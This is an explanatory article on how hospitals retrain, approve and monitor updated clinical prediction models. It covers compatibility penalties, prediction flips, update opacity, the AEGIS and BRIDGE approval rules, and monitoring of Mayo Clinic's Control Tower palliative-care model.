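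**loss = α × cross-entropy + (1 − α) × incompatibility**

Developers choose α between 0 and 1. Setting it to 1 gives ordinary training, and lower values put more weight on preserving the old version's correct rankings.

Incompatibility is one minus rank-based compatibility, but the training software needs a smoothed version of it. The software improves a model through many small changes to its weights, and a small change rarely switches the order of two patients, so a simple count of correct pairs would give it almost nothing to follow. The researchers therefore replace "right" or "wrong" with a number between 0 and 1:

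**1 / (1 + e^(−s × gap))**

The gap is the predicted risk of the patient who died minus that of the patient who survived, and *s* controls how steeply the number rises as the gap widens. With *s* at 10, a gap of 30 percentage points gives 0.95 and a gap of two points gives 0.55. If the survivor's predicted risk was 30 points higher, the result is 0.05. Even a slightly wider gap now lowers the loss. The pairs that the original model clearly separated carry the most weight.

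To make the comparison fair, the researchers produced 150 ordinary updates for each original model and selected the best on a weighted mix of AUROC and compatibility. They selected the specially trained updates in the same way and repeated the whole process 40 times. With equal weights in both training and selection, the results were:

| | Ordinary training | With compatibility penalty | Difference (95% interval) |
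|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-based compatibility | 0.947 | 0.966 | +0.019 (0.005 to 0.035) |
| AUROC | about 0.837 | 0.828 | −0.009 (−0.030 to 0.011) |

An ordinary update reversed about 53 of every 1,000 pairs that the original model had ordered correctly, while a specially trained update reversed about 34. Choosing among ordinary updates could not match this, because even 150 of them covered only part of the possible range of compatibility.

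Ötles and colleagues conclude that compatibility can improve without a significant loss of AUROC, as it did for 57 of the 121 combinations of weights they tried. This is weaker than showing no loss. The interval in the table includes a fall of 0.030, and the researchers set no limit on how large a fall would be acceptable.

In exchange, the specially trained update probably corrects fewer of the original model's mistakes. Suppose the original model's AUROC was 0.80, meaning it ordered 800 of every 1,000 pairs correctly. With the compatibility gain, the update keeps about 15 more of those 800 pairs in the correct order. Since the total number of correct pairs falls by nine, the update must correct about 24 fewer of the pairs that the original model got wrong.

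No doctor or nurse used any of these models, so the study can't show whether clinicians would notice a gain of 0.019 or make better decisions because of it. Ötles and colleagues say nobody yet knows what counts as a good value for their compatibility measure. The measure also doesn't account for what users learn from a model's mistakes. A doctor who has learned to override the old version for a certain kind of patient may keep doing so after an update has fixed the problem, and the compatibility score would still be perfect.

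A single score can also hide large differences between users. An update that makes new mistakes only in older patients might score well across a hospital but badly for a doctor on a geriatric ward. Martinez, Gal and colleagues tailored updates to individual users in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020). In one of their tests, this improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by an average of 13%, with wide variation between users. Tailoring updates this way would be awkward in a hospital, because two doctors caring for the same patient could see different predictions.

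### Predictions that flip after retraining

A hospital can calculate compatibility only when it knows patients' outcomes. It can calculate the flip rate sooner, because that is the share of predictions that change between versions. The flip rate counts corrections and new mistakes alike. In the example with 11 patients, three predictions flip, and two of those are corrections.

Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, measured flips in data from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes, most of them children, who had all worn continuous glucose monitors. The model classified a week as high-risk if it predicted more than three episodes of glucose above 250 mg/dL, each lasting at least three hours.

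The researchers sorted the patients into six successive groups by the date of their first record, then simulated retraining under four strategies. The figures below are averages from the analysis by sex. The last column measures how much predictions for the same patient differ between models retrained on resampled data. Lower values are better.

| Training data | AUROC | Arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|
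| All earlier groups | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| A random sample of earlier groups | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| The latest group only | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| The first group only (no retraining) | 0.61 | 0.11 |

Training on all earlier data gave the most accurate and most stable predictions. Training on the latest group alone was no more accurate on average than never retraining, so patients' predictions would have changed with no average gain in accuracy. The two better strategies also used older records, as the VA's monitoring-based policy did. However, all the models were fairly weak, and a stronger one might flip its predictions less often.

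Up to 7% of predictions flipped between one retraining and the next. Some patients' predictions flipped more often than others'. Bilionis and colleagues call a patient's predictions unstable if more than 20% of them flip.

| Group | Patients with unstable predictions | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Older children | 4.2% | 1.3% (younger) |
| Female | 5.2% | 4.2% (male) |
| Lower household income | 5.4% | 3.6% (higher) |
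| Less educated caregivers | 5.1% | 4.4% (more educated) |

The researchers conclude that instability disproportionately affects vulnerable patients. The evidence is strongest for age. The differences by sex and by caregivers' education are about one patient in 100 or fewer, a handful of people in a study of this size.

The study's conclusion that training on only the latest group of patients consistently widens gaps between demographic groups is also too broad. It fits the average results for age, but this strategy had the smallest gap in sensitivity between male and female patients of the four strategies, at 13 percentage points, compared with 21 without retraining.

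Some predictions flip for reasons that have little to do with new information. When Bilionis and colleagues compared models of nearly equal performance at the same stage of retraining, two models typically disagreed on 20% to 32% of predictions. Developers can therefore often choose among several similarly accurate updates, and could pick one that makes fewer new mistakes. This may work better for the diabetes model than for the intensive-care model, where ordinary updates offered less choice.

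### Update opacity

A doctor who notices that a prediction has flipped cannot tell from the change alone which version of the model to believe. Suppose a doctor sees two patients with the same symptoms and history, one before an update and one after it, and the model suggests a different diagnosis for each. The second diagnosis could be a correction or a new mistake. Hatherley calls this problem update opacity, which occurs when an expert who inspects a model cannot say why the current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input.

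The same puzzle can arise between hospitals that update their copies of a model separately. For example, hospitals train version 2 of the Epic sepsis model on their own patients, so a doctor who moves between hospitals may find that the same patient would get a different score.

Existing explanation tools don't solve the problem. A heat map, for example, shows which parts of an X-ray most influenced the output, but only for the current version.

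Hatherley considers the objection that this holds AI to a double standard, since colleagues change their minds and committees revise clinical guidelines. He replies that a doctor can ask a colleague for reasons, that a minor change to a model can have dramatic effects, and that one model influences far more decisions than one person. The first reply is less persuasive for guidelines, because a doctor can't ask a document for reasons. Hatherley concedes that unexplained changes to guidelines also cause trouble. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, frequent and unclear changes to the rules on protective equipment confused doctors and made them distrustful.

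He examines three remedies. The first is a comparative explanation of why the new version gave one diagnosis when the previous version gave a similar patient a different one. Researchers have done little work on such explanations. Like other after-the-fact explanations from software, they would only approximate the model's reasoning, so a plausible but wrong one could make a doctor overconfident.

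As a second option, developers could issue a change report with each update, covering new performance figures, changes in the training data and known weaknesses. These reports would be impractical for a model that changes every other day. They would also describe the model's general behaviour, which may not help a doctor decide about one patient.

Compatible updates, the third remedy, would cause fewer surprises but leave the remaining ones unexplained. Hatherley objects that they tend to lose some of the accuracy gain that motivated the update.

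Since all three have drawbacks, he suggests that hospitals should often prefer models simple enough for users to follow. In the lung-surgery model described earlier, anyone could compare the old and new weights and see that open-chest surgery now lowered the predicted risk. The comparison would show a surgeon where to be careful, though not why the weight had changed. Simple models are harder to build for mammograms, where the inputs are pixels.

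A doctor may not need a full explanation to use an updated tool safely. In CAJA, participants had to learn when the new version was wrong, which is possible without knowing why. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) move towards this view in *Update Opacity*, treating the problem as a failure to give users access to the changes that matter for their work, in a form they can use.

Under one proposed rule, the supplier measures the system on a fixed list of properties when the hospital first deploys it, and again after every update. If the combined difference from the original figures exceeds a set limit, staff receive a notice. Comparing with the original figures helps to catch a series of small updates that add up to a large change.

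The rule works only if the list includes the right properties. In Ferrario and Hatherley's invented example, the supplier retrains a stroke-triage system after a software upgrade to the hospital's CT scanners. The AUROC rises slightly, but the system now recommends transfer to a specialist centre more often for some elderly patients. A supplier that tracked only the AUROC would have no reason to report this change. Tracking recommendation rates by age group would reveal it, and measuring compatibility might too.

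### Whether compatibility preserves bad habits

A compatible update need not keep the old version's faults, because both measures count only the cases that the old version got right. A new version that corrects every old mistake and makes no new ones scores 100%. In training, however, putting more weight on preserving old results can reduce the number of mistakes the new version corrects.

The objection is stronger when the old version was right for a bad reason. If an evaluator counts the first Epic sepsis model as correct when its score rose only after a doctor ordered antibiotics, a new version that relies less on those orders will look incompatible with it. A compatibility test, like an accuracy test, should count only scores from before staff acted.

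The records may also be misleading. If a false prediction of death leads doctors to stop trying to cure a patient, as in Adam and colleagues' simulation, and the patient then dies, the prediction would be recorded as correct, and an update that repeated it would score higher on compatibility. Sepsis has no universally agreed definition, so the same update could be more compatible under one definition than under another.

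Some of the habits users form with an old model should change when it is updated. The first Epic sepsis model raised so many false alarms that a nurse could reasonably have learned to largely ignore its alerts. If a new version kept every correct alert and removed most of the false ones, it would be perfectly compatible with the old one, but patients would benefit little until the nurse learned to take the alerts more seriously.

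Low compatibility is also easier to justify after a large dataset shift. If the inputs now relate differently to the outcome, a useful update has to behave differently from the old model, and Ötles and colleagues expect compatibility to fall. After routine retraining on similar patients, the same low score would be a reason to question the update.

If a hospital can run both versions on the same patients, as Michigan could with the sepsis model, clinicians can review the patients whom only the old version classified correctly and look for a pattern, such as age or diagnosis. If most of the new mistakes involve older patients, the hospital can warn staff, keep the old version for that group or refuse the update. Mistakes with no pattern are harder to guard against, because staff can't tell which patients need an extra check.

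## Two tests for a new version: AEGIS and BRIDGE

Retraining usually produces several candidate versions of a model, and someone has to decide whether any should replace the one in use. Two research projects published in October 2026 set fixed rules for that decision. AEGIS, from the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, compares each new version with set standards and monitors the version in use. BRIDGE, from a university in Surabaya, Indonesia, checks whether an apparent improvement is likely to be real.

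### Why the best candidate looks too good

Suppose a developer builds ten new versions of a model, all exactly as good as the current one, and tests them on a sample of patients. Chance will shift each version's measured gain in AUROC up or down, typically by about 0.01. If these errors are independent, the best of the ten will appear about 0.015 better than the current model on average, and the best of 100 about 0.025 better. Because of this selection bias, testing the chosen version on the same patients used to select it overstates its benefit. A fair estimate requires different patients.

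Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often developers are misled when they accept any update that scores higher on their validation data. In five collections of datasets, one of them clinical, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates were false improvements, meaning that they did no better than the old version on separate data. Of the updates that gained half a percentage point or less, 38% to 64% were false improvements, compared with at most 4% of those that gained more than two points.

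### How small permitted losses add up

A non-inferiority margin, the largest acceptable loss of performance, is reasonable for a single update, since the update may have other benefits and no measurement is exact. But the margin becomes dangerous if each version is compared only with the one before it. In this example, the original model has an AUROC of 0.85, the margin is 0.01, and every update lowers the AUROC by the full margin.

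| Update | AUROC | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | Accept | Accept |
| 2 | 0.83 | Accept | Refuse |
| 5 | 0.80 | Accept | Refuse |
| 10 | 0.75 | Accept | Refuse |

After ten updates the model has lost 0.10, although no update broke the rule. A hospital that compared each update with the original model would have stopped at the second update.

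A fixed reference alone isn't enough either. If one update raised the AUROC to 0.90, the next could drop it to 0.84 and still pass. A hospital therefore needs to compare a new version with both the original and the one in use.

Feng and colleagues studied which approval policies prevent this gradual decline, known as bio-creep. According to Sunaryono, such policies need a continuing supply of new patients whose outcomes are known.

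### How AEGIS reaches a decision

Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe software that retrains a model on each new batch of patients and decides what to do with the result. They designed it to help manufacturers document updates under change plans that regulators authorise in advance. It keeps three sets of data:

- The training set grows with every batch.
- The fixed evaluation set never changes, and the software never trains on it.
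- The drift set is the newest batch. The software first uses it to test the model in use and then adds it to the training set.

Afdideh and colleagues give the detailed rules for a sepsis model in a preprint from March 2026. The software goes through four decisions in order and stops at the first that applies:

1. **Reject** the new version if its sensitivity is below 0.65 or it fails another safety limit.
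2. Send it to **clinical review** if it is only just above the limits, or if its sensitivity is more than 0.015 below that of the first approved version.
3. **Approve it conditionally**, with closer monitoring, if the new batch shows moderate drift or the software finds a problem with fairness or with how the model weighs its inputs.
4. **Approve** it otherwise.

A separate alarm monitors the model in use. It goes off if the model's sensitivity on the newest batch is below 0.65, if the model does clearly worse on that batch than on the fixed evaluation set, or if the drift score is above 0.90. The drift score is the share of 34 monitored inputs whose values have changed significantly. A score between 0.30 and 0.70 counts as moderate drift.

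### Eleven versions of a sepsis model

The researchers tried these rules on public intensive-care records of 20,336 patients from one hospital. They set aside 4,067 patients for the fixed evaluation set and trained the first version on 8,134. Each of the next five versions added an ordinary batch of about 1,600 patients. The researchers then designed five more batches to trigger particular decisions.

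| Version | New data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Drift score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First training set | 0.723 | 0.933 | 0.00 | Approve |
| 1 | Same hospital | 0.745 | 0.926 | 0.00 | Approve |
| 2 | Same hospital | 0.745 | 0.926 | 0.00 | Approve |
| 3 | Same hospital | 0.742 | 0.926 | 0.00 | Approve |
| 4 | Same hospital | 0.742 | 0.932 | 0.00 | Approve |
| 5 | Same hospital | 0.753 | 0.929 | 0.00 | Approve |
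| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 0.809 | 0.881 | 0.41 | Approve conditionally |
| 7 | Same hospital | 0.702 | 0.950 | 0.00 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 patients with distorted values | 0.697 | 0.956 | 1.00 | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | Same hospital | 0.824 | 0.856 | 0.03 | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 patients with corrupted records | 0.428 | 0.999 | 1.00 | Reject, with alarm |

Version 10 failed because the researchers had marked 80% of the sepsis cases in its new batch as healthy and 30% of the other patients as having sepsis, and had added random noise to the inputs. Its sensitivity was 0.428, far below the minimum of 0.65. A rule with only that minimum would have rejected this version and approved the other ten.

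The rejected version still ranked patients almost as well as the first one, with an AUROC of 0.912 compared with 0.922. Most of the damage came from the alert threshold, which the software sets using training data that now had many wrong labels. A lower threshold could have restored much of the sensitivity, although correcting the records would have been better.

Rejecting a version does not remove bad records from the training set. In the simulation, every batch was added to the training set regardless of the decision, so the next retraining would have included all 25,000 corrupted records. AEGIS relies on experts to check the labels before retraining, but the simulation left out this step.

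These results show that the rules work as written. They do not show how well AEGIS would detect an unplanned problem, as Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge. The version published in *npj Digital Medicine* therefore adds a test of the drift score on real differences between two hospitals. With batches of 100 patients, the score was always higher for the second hospital than for the first, but it averaged only 0.15 and never reached the 0.30 threshold for moderate drift. With batches of 500, every batch from the second hospital reached that threshold, while none from the first hospital did at any batch size.

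The score depends on batch size because a larger batch makes smaller differences statistically significant. A threshold of 0.30 is therefore much less sensitive in a small hospital than in a large one. The score also shows only that the inputs have changed, which may not make the predictions worse.

### Why "approve" and "alarm" can occur together

The two results apply to different models and different patients. At version 8, the researchers added 100 records with grossly distorted values. The model in use failed on those records, which set off the alarm. The new version passed on the fixed evaluation set. It had trained on the distorted records, but they were a tiny part of its 20,994 training records.

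Afdideh and colleagues think an alarm strengthens the case for switching to the new version, but that is true only if the new version does better on the patients who set off the alarm. The approval can't show this, because the fixed evaluation set contains no such patients. If the software rejects the new version while the alarm is on, as it did with version 10, the hospital has no version it can trust and may have to suspend the tool, as Michigan did with its sepsis alerts.

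Version 8 also shows a weakness in the rules, because an exception let it skip clinical review while the model in use was failing. Its sensitivity was 0.026 below that of the first version, beyond the limit of 0.015, and version 7 had gone to clinical review after a smaller drop. The published paper attributes the approval of version 8 to a "gold-standard deferral" linked to the alarm, and reports that the version would otherwise have gone to clinical review.

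Either drop could easily be due to chance. If sepsis was as common in the fixed evaluation set as in the first training set (8.8%), the evaluation set contained about 360 cases. Version 7 would have missed about eight more cases than the first version, and version 8 about two more than version 7. With 360 cases, the margin of error for a single sensitivity figure is about ±0.05, three times the limit that triggers a review.

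AEGIS can also apply a stricter test, which a new version passes only if no part of the confidence interval for the change in performance reaches the largest acceptable loss. Suppose that limit is 0.02 and sensitivity falls by 0.01, with an interval from a loss of 0.03 to a gain of 0.01. The version passes on the measured change alone but fails the stricter test, because the real loss could be 0.03. Afdideh and colleagues recommend the stricter test for samples below about 500 and used the measured change alone because they had 4,067 patients. But only the patients with sepsis count towards sensitivity, so the stricter test would have been appropriate here too.

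### How BRIDGE tests an improvement

BRIDGE uses patients whose outcomes are already known. In most of Sunaryono's tests it had 2,430, of whom 630 served to fit the models and 1,800 to decide on an update. In a typical test it chose among 173 candidates, which changed the alert threshold, combined the current model with one or two others, or did both. The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the 1,800 patients into three groups of 600, called folds.
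2. Choose the best candidate on two folds and compare it with the current model on the third. Do this three times, so that each fold serves once as the judge.
3. Pool the three comparisons and calculate the overall gain.
4. Draw 20,000 random samples from the pooled results, with repeats allowed, and calculate the gain in each. This is called bootstrapping. Find the value that 95% of these gains exceed.
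5. Accept the update only if that value is above 0.005. Then choose the final version using all 1,800 patients.

Steps 2 and 3 address selection bias by evaluating each candidate only on patients whose data were not used to choose it. The bootstrap accounts for chance. If two updates both show a gain of 0.020, but the value from step 4 is 0.009 for one and 0.001 for the other, BRIDGE accepts only the first. The minimum of 0.005 excludes gains too small to justify replacing a working model.

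The developer may choose a different candidate in each of the three rounds, and the final version may differ from all of them. BRIDGE therefore tests how the developer chooses an update, not the exact version the hospital would install.

### Results on 12 clinical tasks

Sunaryono applied BRIDGE to 12 prediction tasks from six sources: mammography, an HIV trial, COVID-19 patients in Mexico, intensive care and two large US health surveys. Each task ran 200 times with different random divisions of the data, for 2,400 decisions in total. The main measure was net benefit, which weighs true positives against false ones:

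**net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p)**

Here *n* is the number of patients and *p* is the risk at which a clinician would act. When *p* is 20%, the last fraction is 0.2 / 0.8, so one true positive offsets four false positives. Sunaryono checked each accepted update on patients set aside from the start.

| | Accept any gain | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|
| Updates accepted | about 2,270 | 1,199 |
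| False improvements among them | 453 (20.0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Accepted updates with a real gain above 0.005, per 100 decisions | 62.4 | 49.9 |

BRIDGE removed every false improvement, but it also rejected about 300 (one in five) of the real gains of more than 0.005, and roughly as many smaller real gains.

The fall from 20.0% to 0% is less certain than it would be with 2,400 independent decisions, because the decisions reuse the same 12 tasks. Treating each task as one observation gives a 95% interval of 4.5 to 40.3 percentage points for the reduction. Some tasks share survey respondents, so the more cautious analysis treats each source as one observation. This gives an interval of 0.0 to 31.9 points, and the reduction is not statistically significant (p = 0.17).

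All 453 false improvements came from the two surveys, where the outcomes were self-reported diagnoses. Three tasks, on kidney disease, stroke and coronary heart disease, accounted for 374 of them. In the other four sources, including intensive care, the simple rule accepted no false improvements, so BRIDGE had none to remove. The result also depends on the measure. When Sunaryono used balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, false improvements were rare under both rules (0.3% and 0.4%). Sunaryono describes the net-benefit run as a re-test, not an independent confirmation, because an earlier run on the same tasks with another measure had failed one of the study's own criteria.

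Sunaryono also switched the parts of BRIDGE on and off to see which of them mattered. On the clinical tasks, the results were:

| Rule | False improvements |
|---|---|
| Accept any gain | 20.0% |
| Choose and judge on different folds | 7.7% |
| Require a minimum gain | 2.7% |
| Use the bootstrap value | 2.7% |
| Use the bootstrap value and a minimum gain | 0.0% |
| All three (BRIDGE) | 0.0% |

On these tasks, separating the folds gave no further benefit once the other two requirements were met, but in another collection it reduced false improvements from 3.4% to 1.2%. Reserving half of the 1,800 patients only for judging also accepted no false improvements on the clinical tasks, and it kept almost as many gains above 0.005 (46.0 per 100 decisions). A hospital could therefore get most of the protection by reserving some patients for judging and distrusting small gains.

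Even a real improvement in net benefit could be hard on staff. The updates BRIDGE accepted raised the number of patients flagged from 98 to 386 per 1,000, adding 91 true positives and 197 false positives. If four false positives cancel out one true positive, the net gain is about 42 true positives per 1,000 patients, but only if staff can respond to almost four times as many alerts. Much of the change probably came from correcting a poor starting point, since the original model flagged patients at a risk of 50%, while the net benefit calculation assumed that clinicians would act at 20%.

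### When the fixed evaluation set grows old

BRIDGE's tests used random samples of the same dataset to choose, judge and check updates, so they show whether a gain was luck but not whether it will last when the patient population changes. AEGIS monitors new patients for drift, but it approves new versions based mainly on a fixed evaluation set, which becomes less representative as patients and equipment change.

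Afdideh and colleagues' second demonstration, in which a model outlined brain tumours on MRI scans, shows what can go wrong. The model's score, from 0 to 1, measured how much its outlines overlapped with experts' outlines. The fixed evaluation set contained 200 patients scanned after treatment. Once the model had learned from all the other post-treatment scans, the researchers began adding pre-treatment scans to its training data. Version 7 scored 0.742 on the fixed set, and the software approved it. Versions 8 to 12 scored between 0.698 and 0.723, and the software rejected all five because they scored lower than version 7.

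The score on the incoming pre-treatment scans rose from 0.84 for version 6 to 0.93 for version 11. The model was probably getting better at this new kind of scan, although some later batches may have been easier. A hospital that mostly scanned patients before treatment might have preferred one of the rejected versions.

Selection bias can also return through the fixed evaluation set. Version 7 had the highest score so far, probably partly by chance, and every later version had to beat that score. Scores varied so much between patients that the gap between 0.742 and 0.723 could be chance. The brain-tumour rules allowed no margin below the last approved version's score, so they could block versions that were just as good.

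A hospital that keeps a working copy of the original model can renew the evaluation set without losing the fixed reference, because it can run the original and the new version on the same recent patients. If the original now scores 0.80 instead of 0.85, a new version that scores 0.82 performs better than the original on today's patients. But the original may have become too weak to be a useful standard, so the hospital also needs a minimum that every version must meet. Afdideh and colleagues chose their sepsis limits for illustration and call for a formal risk assessment before any real use, so the limits could not serve as this minimum.

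### What a clinician adds at the review step

Neither study involved clinicians or measured any effect on care. In the AEGIS simulation, nobody reviewed version 7, and the next retraining replaced it. The rules did not trigger a review of version 9, although a ward would have noticed the change at once. If 8.8% of patients have sepsis, version 9 would catch about 11 more cases per 1,000 patients than version 8 and raise about 91 more false alarms, or about eight for each extra case. By the exchange rate in Sunaryono's study, that would make version 9 worse than version 8.

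AEGIS approved version 9 because it compares a new version's sensitivity with the first version's but only requires specificity to stay above a low minimum. Clinicians can say how many false alarms they would accept to find one more case, as they did in Toronto before CHARTwatch launched. If they set that number before testing, the software can send any version that exceeds it to review.

Compatibility scores count the cases on which two versions disagree but don't show why they disagree. Reviewers can look for the reasons in the patients' records. If version 7 missed about eight more sepsis cases than the first version, a doctor could review every case on which the two disagreed. The doctor might find that the missed patients had mild illness, came from one unit or never had sepsis.

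Doctors can spot faults that none of the performance limits covers. Length of stay in intensive care was among the most influential inputs in the AEGIS sepsis model, and the researchers calculated all the inputs over the whole stay. A doctor would see that nobody knows the full length of a stay when a warning is needed. The software approved eight versions of this model without conditions, although none could have given early warning at the bedside. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and did not intend the model for clinical use.

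Clinicians are less suited to judging whether a small fall in sensitivity is real, because a few memorable cases can mislead them. They need the confidence interval as well as the records. They also need the authority to refuse the new version, and a decision in advance about whether the old one stays in use while they deliberate. If the alarm is on, keeping the old version may be more dangerous than replacing it.

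## Releasing and monitoring updates at Mayo Clinic and other hospitals

A model version that passes every test on stored records can still fail on a ward if a database is slow or the laboratory has given a blood test a new code. Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has published a detailed account of how it checks for such failures in a model called Control Tower. The model identifies inpatients who may need palliative care (specialist help with symptoms and quality of life during a serious illness).

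*Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, 2024) describes Mayo's Control Tower model and the monitoring software that Faust's team built for it. Mayo began using Control Tower in 2018 and runs it on every inpatient at its two hospitals in Rochester. The model uses 126 inputs, such as laboratory results and vital signs, to estimate how likely each patient is to receive a palliative care consultation. Like version 2 of the Epic sepsis model, it uses gradient-boosted trees.

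Its warnings go to the palliative care team. According to the Mayo Clinic News Network, the anaesthesiologist Brian Pickering had imagined a central "traffic controller" who would judge which alerts were valid and urgent before directing anyone to act. Sending the warnings to one team spares ward staff some interruptions, but if an update raises the number of alerts, that team has to deal with all of them.

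### Two checks a week

The data scientists who developed Control Tower also monitored it. Four of them took month-long turns checking a web page every Monday and Thursday. The Monday check caught anything that had broken over the weekend, and the Thursday check left time for a repair before the next weekend. The person who had built the model did not take a turn, because their job was to retrain it if necessary. A check took five to ten minutes if nothing was wrong.

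The page had five screens:

- the risks predicted on each of the last 14 days, next to those for the training data
- each input's recent values, with a rating of how much the input matters to the model
- the history of each input since launch
- the share of missing values for each input
- the number of predictions per day, normally about 80,000 (a zero suggests a broken connection)

The software marked an input red if its values had changed since training, at a significance threshold of 0.05. With 126 inputs, about six would turn red by chance even if nothing had changed. The team therefore had to judge which changes mattered, and members could disagree. Faust gives the example of a 5% shift that one person would ignore and another would treat as urgent. Whoever was on duty emailed the others about any shift, and they discussed whether to act.

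None of the screens showed whether the predictions were right. To check them, the team needed to know which patients had gone on to receive palliative care. It had planned a separate data connection for this but could not finish it before the model's clinical trial began, and other work later took priority. Even with that connection, the check would have been imperfect, because Control Tower prompts the consultations it predicts.

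The team monitored the predicted risks instead. Their average rose by 0.005% a day, which Faust considers too small to matter in practice. If he means percentage points, the rise comes to almost four points over two years, which could be large for a model that predicts near-zero risk for most patients. Without outcome data, the team could not tell whether the hospital's patients had become sicker or the model had started to overestimate their risk.

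### What went wrong

Faust lists 14 errors between August 2019 and May 2023, but the list was collected from old emails, so there were probably others. Thirteen were technical faults. For example, a server restarted without anyone telling the team, a security certificate changed, and an upgrade to Epic's record system caused errors in the model. In April 2023, an unintended update to the code changed the format of the data, and the model failed.

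The remaining error was a dataset shift involving troponin, the heart-damage test that had also caused trouble in Toronto. Control Tower was receiving fewer and fewer troponin results. Doctors were still ordering the test, but the laboratory had adopted a new code that did not exist in the training data. The team linked the new code to the old input, and the model needed no retraining.

Automatic retraining could have made this problem worse. Faust points out that a continuously learning model might have learned to treat the missing results as meaningful, when the right fix was to restore them. His team's policy was to check the data supply for faults first and to retrain only if performance had dropped significantly and stayed low. He also sees a case for routine retraining, if a team has the time, to keep a model in line with current practice.

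### What Mayo told its staff

The palliative care team received a message in one of four colours.

| Colour | Meaning | What staff should do |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | The tool is working normally | Nothing |
| Green | Its layout has changed slightly | Nothing |
| Yellow | It may be less accurate, for example because scores are a day old | Use it at their own discretion |
| Red | It has a serious error, such as an input missing entirely | Stop using it until the team fixes it |

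The scheme is simple enough for a busy clinician to follow, and the yellow and red messages include an instruction as well as a warning. But no colour covers a new version that works as intended but scores some patients differently, which is the change doctors would find hardest to notice. A hospital that copied the scheme could add a fifth colour for it, with a note on which patients the change affects.

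### The cost of building and upkeep

The monitoring software took six months to build. The statistics it produced needed little storage, but the underlying patient data grew by gigabytes a day. The team wanted Control Tower to rescore a patient whenever a new laboratory result arrived, but doing so overloaded the hospital's systems. They switched to updating the scores every four hours and accepted that some would be out of date.

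Routine checks took only 10 to 20 minutes a week, so most of the cost lay in building the software and having staff available to repair it. When Mayo furloughed some IT staff during the pandemic, faults that they would normally have fixed the same day took up to a week to fix, and the model was unavailable for longer. A hospital that budgets only for the checks would have nobody to fix the problems it finds.

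### Mayo's newer tool

Faust's account ends in July 2023, when Control Tower was still in use. Healthcare Innovation's *Mayo Clinic, Bayesian Health Develop Solution to Expand Palliative Care Access* (2026) describes a newer tool that Mayo developed with the company Bayesian Health and built into the hospital's record system. The article does not mention Control Tower by name, so it is unclear whether the new tool has replaced it.

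The evidence for the new tool comes from a randomised trial of "an earlier version of the program", probably Control Tower, in which timely palliative care referrals rose by 44% and readmissions within 60 days fell by 25%. The new tool reportedly keeps learning from clinicians' feedback and local patients. Faust's team had considered continuous learning and saw several obstacles, including the need to check each time that the model had not unlearned something important. If the new tool does change continuously, it will differ more each month from the model tested in the trial, and checking its inputs twice a week would not reveal what it had learned.

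### Months in the background at NYU Langone

Mayo's account mostly covers a model already in use, while NYU Langone Health in New York puts more of its effort into the period before launch. Its chief health informatics officer, Paul Testa, described the process in TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support*. The hospital first runs a new tool in the background for months while physicians and data specialists study how it behaves. It then sends live alerts to a few physicians. For an emergency department tool, these are physician leaders, who judge whether the alerts are accurate, timely and relevant.

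This gives doctors a question they can answer from their own experience. But physician leaders who know they are testing a tool may pay it more attention than a tired colleague would at three in the morning. Colin Walsh of Vanderbilt University Medical Center makes a similar point about training in simulated records, where clinicians have set aside an hour and are not being paged.

Testa was talking about new tools. Repeating the whole process for each small update would take months, so a hospital would probably need a shorter version for recalibration and keep the full one for retraining or replacement.

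### A release, step by step

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an association of health systems and technology companies, recommends a similar sequence in *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026). A hospital should run the tool silently, try it on a small scale and then release it widely. It should later audit the tool to decide whether to keep, improve or retire it. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Governance* adds that a hospital should set explicit thresholds for going ahead or stopping. The table separates what hospitals have reported doing from what they have only been advised to do.

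| Step | Status | Example or source |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Documented for new tools | NYU Langone and Toronto |
| Comparison with the current version | Documented in research | Both Epic sepsis models on the same patients |
| Limited release | Documented | NYU Langone for new tools, a Belgian hospital for changes |
| Notice to staff | Documented | Mayo for faults, the American College of Surgeons for updates |
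| Visible version number | Recommended | Guidance on AI in gynaecology |
| Stopping rule | Mostly recommended | IHI; London's breast-screening trial set limits on recalls |
| Rollback | Recommended | Guidance on AI in gastroenterology |

No hospital described here has reported taking all seven steps for a single update. A hypothetical hospital with 400 inpatients illustrates how they fit together. Its current model triggers alerts for 5% of patients a day, and a retrained version would trigger them for 8%.

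In a silent trial, the hospital runs both versions on all 400 patients for four weeks, but staff see only the current version's alerts. The current version produces 20 alerts a day and the new one 32. If each alert takes ten minutes, the 12 extra alerts will add two hours of staff work a day, or 14 hours a week.

Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how many of the 12 patients need help they would not otherwise have received. Staff spend 40 minutes for each such patient if there are three, and two hours if there is only one. The silent trial can help estimate this number, because patients whom only the new version flagged received care without its alert. The hospital can count how many of them deteriorated, but it still has to judge how many an alert would have helped.

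Statistical tests can then show whether the new version's gain is likely to be real, but not whether the ward has two spare hours a day.

In a limited release, the new version goes live on one ward of 40 patients, where alerts rise from two a day to about three. This tests whether the alerts reach the right phone and make sense to the nurse who reads them, which a silent trial cannot do. It is a poor test of workload, because nobody would notice about one extra alert a day in a single shift.

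Before the release, staff learn the date, the expected number of alerts and the kinds of patients whose scores will change most. When a new tool goes live, Vanderbilt places clinicians who already know it beside their colleagues to answer questions. Mayo sends staff a newsletter about its clinical systems on the same day every month, which would work for announcing a planned update but would be too slow for warning staff about a faulty one.

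The version number should appear in the alert and in the stored prediction. This matters most during a limited release, when two versions are running in the same building. A patient who moves from the trial ward to another ward may lose an alert even though their condition hasn't changed. Without a version number, the receiving doctor could mistake this for recovery.

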